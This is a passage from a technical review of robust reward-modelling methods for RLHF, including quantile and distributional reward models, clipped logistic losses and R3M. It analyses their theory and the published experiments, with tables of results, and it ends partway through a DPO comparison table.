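| 1% quantile | −37σ | +0.38σ |

A single rating's influence is still bounded, but the bound for low ratings is four times as large at the 10% quantile as at the median. A rating just below the 10% quantile shifts that quantile as much as a rating 5.1 standard deviations below the mean shifts the mean.

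Dorka tested a related way to favour responses with few bad ratings. Training maximises the average of −e^(−kr) over the predicted quantiles r instead of the average reward, where k sets how much low values matter. With k = 5, this function is 148 times as steep at a reward of 0 as at a reward of 1. A response equally likely to earn 0 or 1 has an average reward of 0.5, but it counts the same as one certain to earn 0.14. The Huber loss does the opposite, since it limits the influence of extreme values.

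Dorka trained two language models on HH-RLHF prompts, one with this cautious function and one with QRM's ordinary score. The first ended with higher predicted quantiles from 5% to 25% and about the same average reward. However, both the training signal and the measurements came from QRM, so the result shows only that training can raise the predicted low quantiles. No one checked whether people would find fewer of the responses very bad.

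### Inferring a spread from comparisons

Most preference datasets contain no attribute scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, try to infer the spread from A-or-B labels alone. They focus on hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions the rater followed.

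Their mean-and-variance model gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, with mean μ and standard deviation s. It assumes that a comparison draws one reward from each distribution and that the higher draw wins. The probability that A beats B is then

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B))/√(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of each label. A second version, the categorical model, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced reward values, so it can represent two separate peaks.

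To be cautious, one can score a response by its 1% quantile, which is μ − 2.33s in the normal version. In one example, the prompt was a request for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The model predicted a higher mean for the harmful answer than for the refusal, but also a larger spread, so the refusal had the higher 1% quantile.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran their main test on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In the original data, a model could infer the criterion from the prompt, because the harmlessness pairs mostly had prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human raters, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

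They then trained reward models from Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher, and helpfulness accuracy is how often the scores agree with human labels on ordinary requests.

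| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

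Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself. When scored by their means, both new models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model, which did so in 47 pairs. Scoring by a low quantile instead cut the categorical model's harmful choices from 60 to 25. The mean-and-variance model made 38 with the low quantile, but a gap of nine pairs from the standard model could be due to chance.

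The models' reward distributions also reflected the fact that the labels followed two criteria. In the mean-and-variance model, differences between responses' means accounted for 89% of the variance in rewards with helpfulness labels and 77% with harmlessness labels, but only 53% with both. The remaining variance was within the reward distributions of single responses.

The low quantile worked here because the unfavourable judgements of harmful answers were correct. They also made up about half of the labels, so this didn't test how the method handles outliers. A hostile group that consistently voted against good answers could lower those answers' 1% quantiles in the same way.

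### Why A-or-B labels barely determine the spread

Comparisons don't show how much a rater likes either response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove with a small example that this can make it impossible to tell which response has the higher average value across raters. Suppose every rater values A at 0. In one population, half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Half the raters prefer B in both populations, so no method can tell the populations apart using any number of comparisons.

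Assuming normal distributions doesn't solve the problem for a single pair. If 84% of raters prefer A, the formula above requires only that the difference in means equal √(s(A)² + s(B)²). Both of these cases fit that vote exactly:

| | Mean of A | s(A) | Mean of B | s(B) | 1% quantile of A | 1% quantile of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.77 | −2.31 |
| Case 2 | 1 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.31 | −0.23 |

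The low quantile favours A in the first case and B in the second, although the labels are the same.

Comparing more responses to the same prompt can narrow the possible means and standard deviations. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that adding a constant to every mean never affects the predicted votes, and neither does multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number. These changes also preserve the order of the low quantiles. Setting them aside leaves 2n − 2 unknowns for n responses, while comparing every pair gives n(n − 1)/2 vote shares. It therefore takes at least four responses to get as many vote shares as unknowns, and each share requires many raters.

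A neural network can predict a spread for each response even when each prompt has only two responses, because it shares parameters across prompts. The prediction then depends heavily on which texts the network treats as similar. When Fang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on HelpSteer2 comparisons, its predicted means and spreads were strongly correlated, so the spread added little separate information.

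### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels to each response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold t₁ and one for whether it exceeds a higher threshold t₂. These anchor labels sort responses into bad, middling and good, which is a coarse version of the absolute scores that QRM needs.

Two thresholds are enough to determine both the mean and the spread of a normal distribution. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the shares of raters who put the response above t₁ and t₂. Then

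s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + s·z₁.

For example, let the thresholds be −1 and 1. If 84% of raters put a response above −1 and 16% put it above 1, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so μ = 0 and s = 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, μ is still 0 but s is 2. Training adds the loss on the anchor labels, with a weight of 0.1, to the loss on the comparisons. The error bound that Fang and colleagues prove depends on the size of the smaller dataset, so extra comparisons can't make up for too few anchor labels.

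In simulations with known means and spreads, the anchors improved the estimates of both. They still helped when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels.

Real preference datasets rarely have such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They scored every response with a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. The accuracies below are for reward models with 8 billion parameters. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences.

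| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer2: RewardBench | HelpSteer2: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 61.8% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 61.0% | 87.6% | 61.3% |

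The anchors helped most on RewardBench after training on MultiPref. On human preferences they changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.4 points compared with the model without anchors.

These gains may not come from a better estimate of the spread. The Skywork model that supplied the anchors scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so its labels also contain information about which responses are good. The Bradley-Terry baselines were trained without those labels, and a fairer test would include them. The proof also assumes that anchor labels and comparisons reflect the same distribution of human opinion, but a single score from one AI judge doesn't show how much people disagree.

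Fang and colleagues also tested low-quantile scoring. They generated up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, used the reward model to pick the best, and graded that pick with a separate reward model. Choosing by a lower quantile gave higher grades. One likely reason is that the top scorer among 64 responses often has an overestimated mean, and a low quantile subtracts a multiple of the spread from the mean, which penalises uncertain estimates. This benefit wouldn't depend on whether the harshest raters were right. Because the grader was another reward model, the test doesn't show whether people would prefer the more cautious choices.

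## The Huber loss on A-or-B labels

Most preference datasets record only which response won, with no graded ratings or anchor labels. Huber's cap helps less on such data because the logistic loss already limits each label's influence. A cap can lower that limit further, but the fitted rewards then carry less information about how strongly raters prefer one response to another.

### Squared error on the margin

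Some developers use squared error with A-or-B labels. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPO (identity preference optimisation), a variant of DPO. Its loss is (m − 1/2)², where m is the margin in implied rewards. As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, this sets a target margin of 1/2 for every pair, however clear or narrow the preference. The fixed target is meant to prevent overfitting. When all the labels on a pair agree, the logistic loss keeps raising the margin indefinitely, whereas squared error stops at 1/2.

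The next table shows how hard one label pulls its margin upwards. The last two columns are for the clipped logistic loss, defined below.

| Margin | Squared error (IPO) | Logistic | Clipped, λ = 0.5 | Clipped, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 61 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| −3 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Under squared error, a label at a margin of −30 pulls 61 times as hard as a label on which the model is undecided, compared with twice as hard under the logistic loss. Squared error also pulls down the margins of labels that the model already predicts with confidence. The same flaw made correct A-or-B labels look like outliers when Xu and colleagues applied the Huber loss to them.

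If a share p of raters prefers A, the pulls from the two labels under IPO balance at a reward difference of p − 1/2, so a 60% vote gives 0.1 and a unanimous vote gives 0.5. Uniform flips at rate ε multiply every such difference by 1 − 2ε. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and labels are unlimited, the flips shrink all the weights by that factor and leave the ranking of responses unchanged. The unbounded pull is harmful when errors are concentrated on pairs where the model gives a much higher reward to the response labelled worse.

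The choice between these losses may matter less in practice than it appears from the table. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, IPO and other losses on a summarisation task and found similar performance after tuning β for each.

### Capping the slope of the logistic loss

*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) applies Huber's idea to the logistic loss in classification. Reward modelling is also a classification problem, where the input is a pair of responses and the class is which response was preferred.

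Their clipped logistic loss has a slope of magnitude

min(σ(−m), λ).

The loss equals −log σ(m) for margins m above log((1 − λ)/λ) and continues as a straight line with slope −λ below that point. R3M, which estimates a correction for each suspect label, uses the same loss in a different form.

The logistic loss is already nearly a straight line at very negative margins, so capping its slope there changes little. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) contrasts it with the exponential loss, e^(−m), which an older classification method, AdaBoost, minimises. At a margin of −10, the exponential loss is about 22,000 and the logistic loss about 10. Moving from the exponential to the logistic loss therefore improved robustness much more than capping the slope of the logistic loss can.

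A cap of λ = 0.9 affects only margins below −2.2 and reduces the pull there by at most a tenth. With λ = 0.5, a label to which the model gives a very low probability has the same pull as one to which it gives a probability of 50%. Reducing the pull of the unlikely label further requires a λ below 0.5, which also caps the pull of some labels with a probability above 50%. At λ = 0.1, the cap applies to every label with a margin below 2.2, including those with a probability of nearly 90%.

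### What the cap does to the fitted margin

Suppose a share p of raters prefers A, with p above 1/2, and let z be the fitted reward difference between A and B. For λ up to 1/2, the optimum follows in three steps:

1. At a positive z, each label for B has a margin of −z. Its uncapped slope would be σ(z), which is above 1/2, so the cap reduces it to λ. These labels pull z down with a total strength of (1 − p)λ.
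2. Each label for A has a margin of z. If its slope is below the cap, these labels pull z up with a total strength of pσ(−z).
3. The pulls balance when σ(−z) = λ(1 − p)/p. The right-hand side is below λ because p is above 1/2, so the assumption in step 2 holds.

Solving for z gives z = log(p/(λ(1 − p)) − 1). The plain logistic loss gives log(p/(1 − p)).

| Raters who prefer A | Plain logistic | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
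|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2.24 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.69 | 2.64 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 3.37 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 | 4.49 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.28 | 6.90 |

The cap weakens the minority's votes more than the majority's, so every margin grows. For small λ, it adds roughly log(1/λ) to the margin, whether the vote was close or not. The margin of the 99% pair is 11 times that of the 60% pair under the plain loss, but only 2.6 times at λ = 0.1. This ratio approaches 1 as λ falls towards zero, so the loss acts more and more like a majority vote.

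The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), reaches that limit, and SLiC, another alternative to DPO, uses it. For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the majority's choice leads by exactly 1, whether 51% or 99% of the votes went to that choice.

Below λ = 1/2, the fitted margin also jumps at an even split. At λ = 0.1, it goes from −2.2 to 2.2 as the vote share passes 50%. Suppose 101 raters split 51 to 50 and one of them switches sides. The plain logistic margin moves from 0.02 to −0.02, but the clipped one moves from 2.2 to −2.2. The clipped loss is meant to limit the influence of single labels, but on close pairs it gives one label far more influence. A single rating can also move the median a long way when ratings cluster at both ends of a scale.

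Menon and colleagues prove that for any λ above zero the optimal margin has the majority's sign. They also prove that one can always recover the vote share from the margin if λ is at least 1/2, but not if it is lower. With a lower λ and an exact tie, every margin between −log((1 − λ)/λ) and log((1 − λ)/λ) gives the same loss, so the margin isn't unique. Away from a tie, the vote share is still recoverable, but by a different formula from the logistic function. For a positive optimal margin z and λ up to 1/2, it is

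p = λ/(λ + σ(−z)).

At λ = 0.1, a margin of 2.64 corresponds to a 60% vote. The logistic function would give 93%.

Reinforcement learning uses the raw rewards, so the inflated margins affect the policy. For a 60% pair with β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by 1.5 under the plain loss and by 14 under λ = 0.1. A larger β would reduce this factor but also weaken the effect of clear preferences.

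The cap doesn't undo the effect of uniform flips either. Flipping 30% of labels reduces the gap between the margins of a 90% pair and a 60% pair from 1.79 to 0.50 under the plain loss, and from 1.85 to 0.54 under the capped loss with λ = 0.1. The clipped margins are larger, but the gap shrinks by almost the same proportion.

### Gradient clipping as a Huber loss

Developers often clip gradients to keep training stable. If the gradient of the loss is longer than a threshold τ, they scale it down to length τ. Menon and colleagues show when clipping is equivalent to changing the loss.

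For a single label, the gradient is the slope of the loss times the gradient of the margin with respect to the model's parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of the margin is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, which has length L. Clipping the label's gradient at τ therefore caps the slope at τ/L. If L is the same for all pairs, the result is the clipped logistic loss with λ = τ/L.

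If L varies, pairs with large feature differences get a lower cap, which can help considerably. In the earlier example of ten pairs, one wrong label with a feature difference of 10 outweighed nine correct labels with a difference of 1. Capping every slope at λ = 0.5 leaves the fitted weight at −0.02, and λ = 0.1 makes it worse, at −0.23. Clipping each label's gradient at 0.5 instead gives a weight of 2.83, which ranks all nine pairs with correct labels in the right order. The clipping limits the wrong label's gradient to 0.5, when it could otherwise reach 10.

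Standard practice is to clip the average gradient of a whole batch. This shortens the step but leaves the relative weights of the labels within the batch unchanged, so it isn't equivalent to any change in the loss. A batch with many contradicted labels may still have less effect on training than it would without clipping.

*Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) gives some evidence that clipping helps in practice, in a training method that estimates gradients from changes in the loss instead of calculating them directly. With up to 40% injected label noise, clipping gave higher test accuracy, and corrupted examples triggered the clip more often than clean ones. The accuracy gain disappeared at 50% noise.

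### Data that defeat every convex loss of this kind

The clipped logistic loss is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as the margin rises. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, prove that this is a serious weakness when the model is linear. Their theorem covers convex losses that have a continuous slope, never increase with the margin, are still falling at a margin of zero, and approach zero at large margins. The logistic loss and its clipped version both meet these conditions.

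For any such loss and any flip rate between 0 and 50%, there is a dataset where some linear model gets every clean label right, but the linear model that minimises the loss on the flipped labels gets half the clean labels wrong, the same as guessing. The theorem is about boosting, which builds a classifier by adding up many weak ones, but this part concerns only the minimum of the loss, so it also applies to a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features.

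The construction needs only two features and four pairs of responses. In each pair, the first response is truly better. The table lists the first response's features minus the second's, with the dataset's small parameter γ set to 1/24. It also shows the margins that result from unlimited labels with 20% of them flipped.

| Pair | Feature difference | Margin, logistic | Margin, clipped at λ = 0.27 |
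|---|---|---|---|
| "Large margin" | (1, 0) | 1.60 | 3.01 |
| "Puller" | (1/24, 5/24) | 0.72 | 1.75 |
| Two "penalizers" | (1/24, −1/24) | −0.06 | −0.20 |

Weights of 1 and 0 would rank all four pairs correctly. The logistic loss instead gives weights of 1.60 and 3.16, and the clipped loss gives 3.01 and 7.80. Both sets of weights rank the two penalizer pairs incorrectly.

With 20% flips, the expected logistic loss on each pair is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Reaching that margin on the penalizers through the first feature alone would require a weight of 33. The large-margin pair would then also have a margin of 33, and each flipped label on it would add a very large loss. The fit therefore keeps the first weight small and raises the second, which increases the puller's margin. The puller outweighs both penalizers because its second feature is five times as large as a penalizer's.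 A cap reduces the loss from flipped labels on the large-margin pair, but that loss still grows with the margin, so the trade-off remains.

On these four pairs, the logistic fit fails when the flip rate exceeds about 5% and the clipped fit fails when it exceeds about 8%, so clipping helps only slightly. At a lower flip rate, the same failure would occur only on a dataset with a smaller γ.

The theorem does not cover IPO's squared error, because that loss rises again beyond the target margin. Even with clean labels, however, it gives weights of 0.55 and 1.27 on this dataset, which also misrank the penalizers.

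Menon and colleagues also present the theorem as a limit on gradient clipping. Their argument assumes that the feature differences all have the same length, which isn't true in this example. Clipping each label's gradient to a length of 0.1 would rank all four pairs correctly with 20% of the labels flipped. This clipping may fail on other data, but this dataset doesn't prove that it does.

### Replicating the synthetic tests

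To test the theory, Menon and colleagues drew 1,000 points close to those in the construction, together with their mirror images, and flipped 45% of the labels. They trained linear classifiers and measured accuracy on 500 clean points, repeating the test 500 times. The logistic loss and its clipped version both did badly, but a partly clipped loss from the same paper, which flattens out at very negative margins and so limits the damage, often separated the classes almost perfectly.

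Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, rewrote the experiments from scratch. With 45% of labels flipped, they couldn't reproduce the published figure, though their results showed the same trend. With 20% flipped, their figure nearly matched the original. The logistic and clipped losses did no better than chance, as in the calculation above, while the partly clipped loss classified every point correctly.

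They also found that the paper had misreported the cap as λ = 1, which would leave the logistic loss unchanged because its slope never exceeds 1. The original researchers confirmed that they had used about 0.26.

A second test had 10,000 ordinary points and 50 outliers, with one feature. The ordinary points lay around 1 or −1, with labels matching their sign, and the outliers lay around 200 or −200, with the opposite labels. Adding the outliers moved the best weight from a positive value to zero under both the logistic loss and the clipped loss with λ = 0.1. The replication found the same. As with the ten pairs, a cap on the slope doesn't protect against extreme features. The outliers are only 0.5% of the data, but at a weight of zero, the gradient from 50 points at a distance of 200 cancels the gradient from 10,000 points at an average distance of 1.

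### From linear models to large reward models

The theorem shows that each loss fails on some dataset, but not that real preference data resemble that dataset. It also depends on the model being linear. It therefore doesn't imply that a large reward model trained on noisy labels will do no better than guessing. Long and Servedio explain that a linear model has to choose between many errors with a small loss and a few with a large loss, while a model free to fit any function could keep the loss equally small on all its errors.

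Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) tested this explanation in *What killed the Convex Booster?* by changing the model and keeping the losses. On the same kind of data, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers made the best possible predictions with the same convex losses that made linear models fail. A tree can predict the log-odds of the noisy labels at each point, which have the right sign for any flip rate below 50%. These results concern fitting a known dataset, so they don't show how well a flexible model predicts new pairs. A neural network flexible enough to avoid the linear models' trade-off may also memorise wrong labels.

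A reward model usually ends in a linear layer, but training also changes the features feeding it. The theorem is therefore most relevant when a developer freezes the rest of the network, as Dorka did for the quantile functions in QRM. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) proves that, even without label errors, a linear reward fitted with a broad class of convex losses can rank B above A when every rater prefers A. The result covers the logistic loss with or without a cap.

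Choosing suitable comparisons can prevent this. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimous preferences if the feature differences are equally long and point uniformly in all directions. The four pairs above violate both conditions. Real datasets probably do too, but a developer could check how unequal the lengths are before training.

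Experimental results on language models look much better than the worst case. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, IPO and SLiC, flipping 0 to 50% of the labels in steps of 5 percentage points. They used two sets of statements about AI behaviour, in which the model had to learn which of two answers to prefer. Accuracy fell only at high flip rates on the set where the average internal representations of positive and negative statements were 18.3 apart, but at much lower ones on the set where they were 5.1 apart. All three losses showed this pattern.

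Im and Li also prove that error stays close to zero for well-separated data with enough samples, even at flip rates not far below 50%. The proof covers only the early part of training. DPO starts with every margin at zero, so under any of these losses every label initially has equal weight in the gradient, and the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones because there are more of them. The shape of the loss matters only once the margins have spread out. The result is therefore reassuring about short training runs on clear preferences, but it gives no reason to prefer one loss over another.

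Most tests of clipping in neural networks use image classification. Menon and colleagues clipped batch gradients at 0.1, which they treat as similar to the clipped loss, and Mizrahi and colleagues repeated the test. The table shows accuracy on clean test images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and CIFAR-100 has a hundred, so the correct label can still be the most common one when 60% of the labels are wrong.

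| Dataset | Labels corrupted | Original: plain | Original: clipped | Replication: plain | Replication: clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 92.4% | 88.3% | 95.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 61.4% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 66.6% | 28.8% | 75.4% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 29.9% | 14.7% | 45.8% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 11.4% | 9.0% | 26.7% | 12.9% |

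In the replication, clipping raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 24 points at the highest noise level, far more than in the original study. On CIFAR-100, it greatly reduced accuracy in both studies, even with clean labels. Both studies used a threshold of 0.1 throughout instead of tuning it for each dataset, and that value was evidently too low for CIFAR-100.

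## Estimating a correction for each suspect label

The clipped logistic loss limits the influence of unlikely labels but doesn't identify which ones are suspect. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces R3M (Robust Reward Modeling for RLHF), which is meant to do both. R3M gives each comparison its own correction inside the Bradley-Terry model, much as Huber-LASSO does in least squares, and treats labels with non-zero corrections as outliers.

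### How R3M works

Let m be the margin of a comparison and δ its correction. R3M gives the recorded label probability σ(m + δ). A correction of zero gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A positive correction makes the label more likely than the rewards alone imply, so the rewards don't have to fully explain the label. Bukharin and colleagues interpret δ as a rater's bias or mistake on one comparison. They make no assumption about its cause, so δ can also represent deliberate mislabelling.

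Large corrections could explain every label and leave nothing for the rewards to learn, so R3M penalises them. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute m with the current reward model.
2. Hold m fixed and find the best δ. For a positive δ, the first term falls at a rate of σ(−(m + δ)) and the penalty rises at a rate of λ. The two rates are equal when m + δ = log(1/λ − 1). A negative δ would increase both terms, so the solution is δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0).
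3. Hold δ fixed and take one gradient step on the reward model's parameters.

The formula in the second part adds almost no computation to training. The same procedure works for DPO, with m as the margin in implied rewards.

A label gets a correction exactly when the model gives it a probability below 1 − λ, and the correction raises that probability to 1 − λ. The choice of λ therefore decides what counts as an outlier:

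| Margin | Probability of the label | Correction, λ = 0.75 | Correction, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 2.20 |
| −1 | 27% | 0 | 3.20 |
| −3 | 5% | 1.90 | 5.20 |

At λ = 0.75, R3M corrects only labels to which the model gives a probability below 25%. At λ = 0.1, it corrects every label with a probability below 90%, including many that match the model's prediction.

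### The corrections amount to a cap

Substituting the best δ back into the loss gives the function that the reward model minimises. This short derivation is not in the paper. It uses c = log(1/λ − 1), so that σ(c) = 1 − λ.

1. If m is at least c, the correction is zero and the loss is −log σ(m).
2. If m is below c, the correction is c − m and the loss is −log(1 − λ) + λ(c − m). This is a straight line with slope −λ.
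3. At m = c, both expressions equal −log(1 − λ) and both have slope −λ, so the pieces join smoothly.

The result is exactly the clipped logistic loss. The gradient steps also match, because the slope for a corrected label with δ held fixed is −σ(−(m + δ)), which equals −λ. R3M's algorithm is therefore gradient descent on the clipped loss. A developer who capped the slope at λ without computing any corrections would get the same reward model, including its inflated margins and failures on difficult data.

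The corrections are still useful as a list of suspect labels, but one can make a similar list from any reward model by picking out the labels to which it assigns low probability. Such a list will include labels from honest raters who disagree with the majority. When λ is at least one half and each pair has many raters, R3M flags all the minority's labels whenever the majority's share exceeds λ. If honest raters split 80 to 20 and λ is 0.75, R3M flags all 20 minority labels.

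### What the theorem covers

Bukharin and colleagues also prove an error bound for the case where every combination of prompt and response has its own reward. Let there be K such combinations and n labels, of which s are corrupted. Write D for the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences on the training pairs. With high probability,

D + (1/n) Σ(estimated δ − true δ)² ≤ (4/γ²) × (4s/n + C₀K/n).

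Here C₀ is a constant, and γ depends on the largest reward difference and the largest correction that the theorem allows. The term K/n is the usual error rate for clean labels. If s is no larger than K, the corrupted labels change that rate by at most a constant factor. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that R3M can learn the true reward and identify the outliers if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset.

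However, the theorem sets λ to 1/n, and at that value R3M makes no corrections. Its objective averages the first term over the comparisons but adds up the penalties:

(1/n) Σ −log σ(m + δ) + λ Σ|δ|.

Multiplying the objective by n doesn't change the solution, and it turns the penalty on each comparison into nλ|δ|, which is |δ| when λ = 1/n. The first term falls at a rate below 1 as δ grows, so any non-zero correction raises the penalty by more than it lowers the first term. Every estimated correction is therefore zero, and the theorem describes the plain logistic fit with limits on the size of the rewards.

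The NeurIPS version of the paper has the same problem. Bukharin and colleagues use the same objective there, and their proof requires λ to be at least the steepest slope with respect to any correction. They show that this slope is at most 1/n and set λ to 1/n.

The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer R3M to ordinary reward modelling, which has the same guarantee. It also doesn't show that R3M finds outliers. When all the estimates are zero, the second term on the left is the sum of the squared true corrections divided by n. That term shrinks because corrupted labels become rarer, even though the method has identified none of them. The experiments use penalties of 0.1 to 0.9 per comparison, while the theorem's choice corresponds to a penalty of 1.

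The bound is also very loose. If no reward difference exceeds 2 and no correction exceeds 4, then 4/γ² is about 660,000. The squared error of a reward difference then can't exceed 16, so the bound is informative only if fewer than about six labels in a million are corrupted. The constants in such theorems are often larger than necessary, but the dependence on s/n, the share of corrupted labels, would be a problem even with smaller constants. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, object that the share of wrong labels in real preference data doesn't shrink as developers collect more of it.

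### Experiments on robot control

The first experiments train simulated robots to move, using three tasks called HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. The simulator supplies a true reward, so the researchers could generate preference labels from it and corrupt them in known ways. They used three kinds of noise:

- **Random:** the simulated rater prefers A with probability σ((r(A) − r(B))/τ), where r is the true reward and τ is 1, 2 or 3. Larger values bring the choices closer to coin tosses.
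- **Short-sighted:** the rater compares two sequences of 16 steps but gives earlier steps less weight. Each step back in time multiplies the weight by 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.
- **Irrational:** the rater gets the clearest pairs wrong. In each batch of 64 pairs, the labels of the 4, 8 or 16 pairs with the largest true differences are reversed.

A small neural network learned a reward from the labels, and reinforcement learning then trained a policy on that reward. The score is the policy's true return divided by the return of a policy trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that the noisy labels did not reduce the return. The table shows some of the 27 settings, with means and standard deviations over ten runs.

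| Task | Noise | Plain logistic | R3M | λ chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random, τ = 3 | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 0.89 ± 0.12 | 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Short-sighted, 0.3 | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.11 | 0.4 |
| HalfCheetah | Irrational, 4 of 64 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.8 |
| HalfCheetah | Irrational, 16 of 64 | 0.09 ± 0.25 | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 0.5 |
| Ant | Random, τ = 2 | 0.67 ± 0.34 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.1 |
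| Ant | Irrational, 8 of 64 | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.3 |
| Hopper | Random, τ = 2 | 0.41 ± 0.23 | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Hopper | Irrational, 16 of 64 | 0.08 ± 0.15 | 0.16 ± 0.13 | 0.2 |

R3M did better in every setting except HalfCheetah with 4 of 64 labels reversed. Many of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The gain of 0.10 on HalfCheetah at τ = 3 is about one standard error, while the gain of 0.24 on Hopper at τ = 2 is about three.

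R3M won 26 of 27 settings, which would still be strong evidence if both methods had been tuned equally, but it had nine times as many configurations to choose from. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the team tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for the plain loss. For R3M they tried each combination with nine values of λ, or 81 configurations in total. They then chose the configuration whose policy earned the highest return, the same measure they report. If all configurations were equally good, runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the same ten runs served for tuning and reporting, the best of 81 averages would beat the best of nine by about 0.06 through luck alone, which is as large as many of the reported gains.

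The chosen values of λ also don't fit the idea of a few outliers among mostly good labels. In 15 of the 27 settings, λ was below 0.5, so R3M corrected even labels on which the model was undecided. The clearest case is Hopper at τ = 2, where the random noise follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with every reward divided by τ, so there are no outliers to find. With enough labels, the plain loss would learn the right order. R3M still had one of its largest gains in this setting, at λ = 0.1. If that gain is real, it probably comes from how the loss behaves with limited data, not from singling out bad labels.

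Both methods failed when a quarter of the labels were reversed on the clearest pairs. A cap reduces the influence of such labels, but they still push the model in the wrong direction, and reversing the clearest pairs damages the learned ranking most.

### Experiments on language models

Bukharin and colleagues also combined R3M with DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on two human-labelled datasets, HH-RLHF for dialogue and a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each task, the trained model and its reference model answered 800 test prompts. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each pair of answers in both orders, and a model won only if Claude picked its answer both times.

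The preprint gives one win rate for each method, and the NeurIPS version gives means over three seeds. "Filtering" means training with DPO, dropping the pairs whose margins fall below a threshold, and training again from the start, which doubles the training compute.

| Method | Dialogue, preprint | Dialogue, NeurIPS | Summaries, preprint | Summaries, NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.2% ± 3.9 | 57.7% | 60.0% ± 1.0 |
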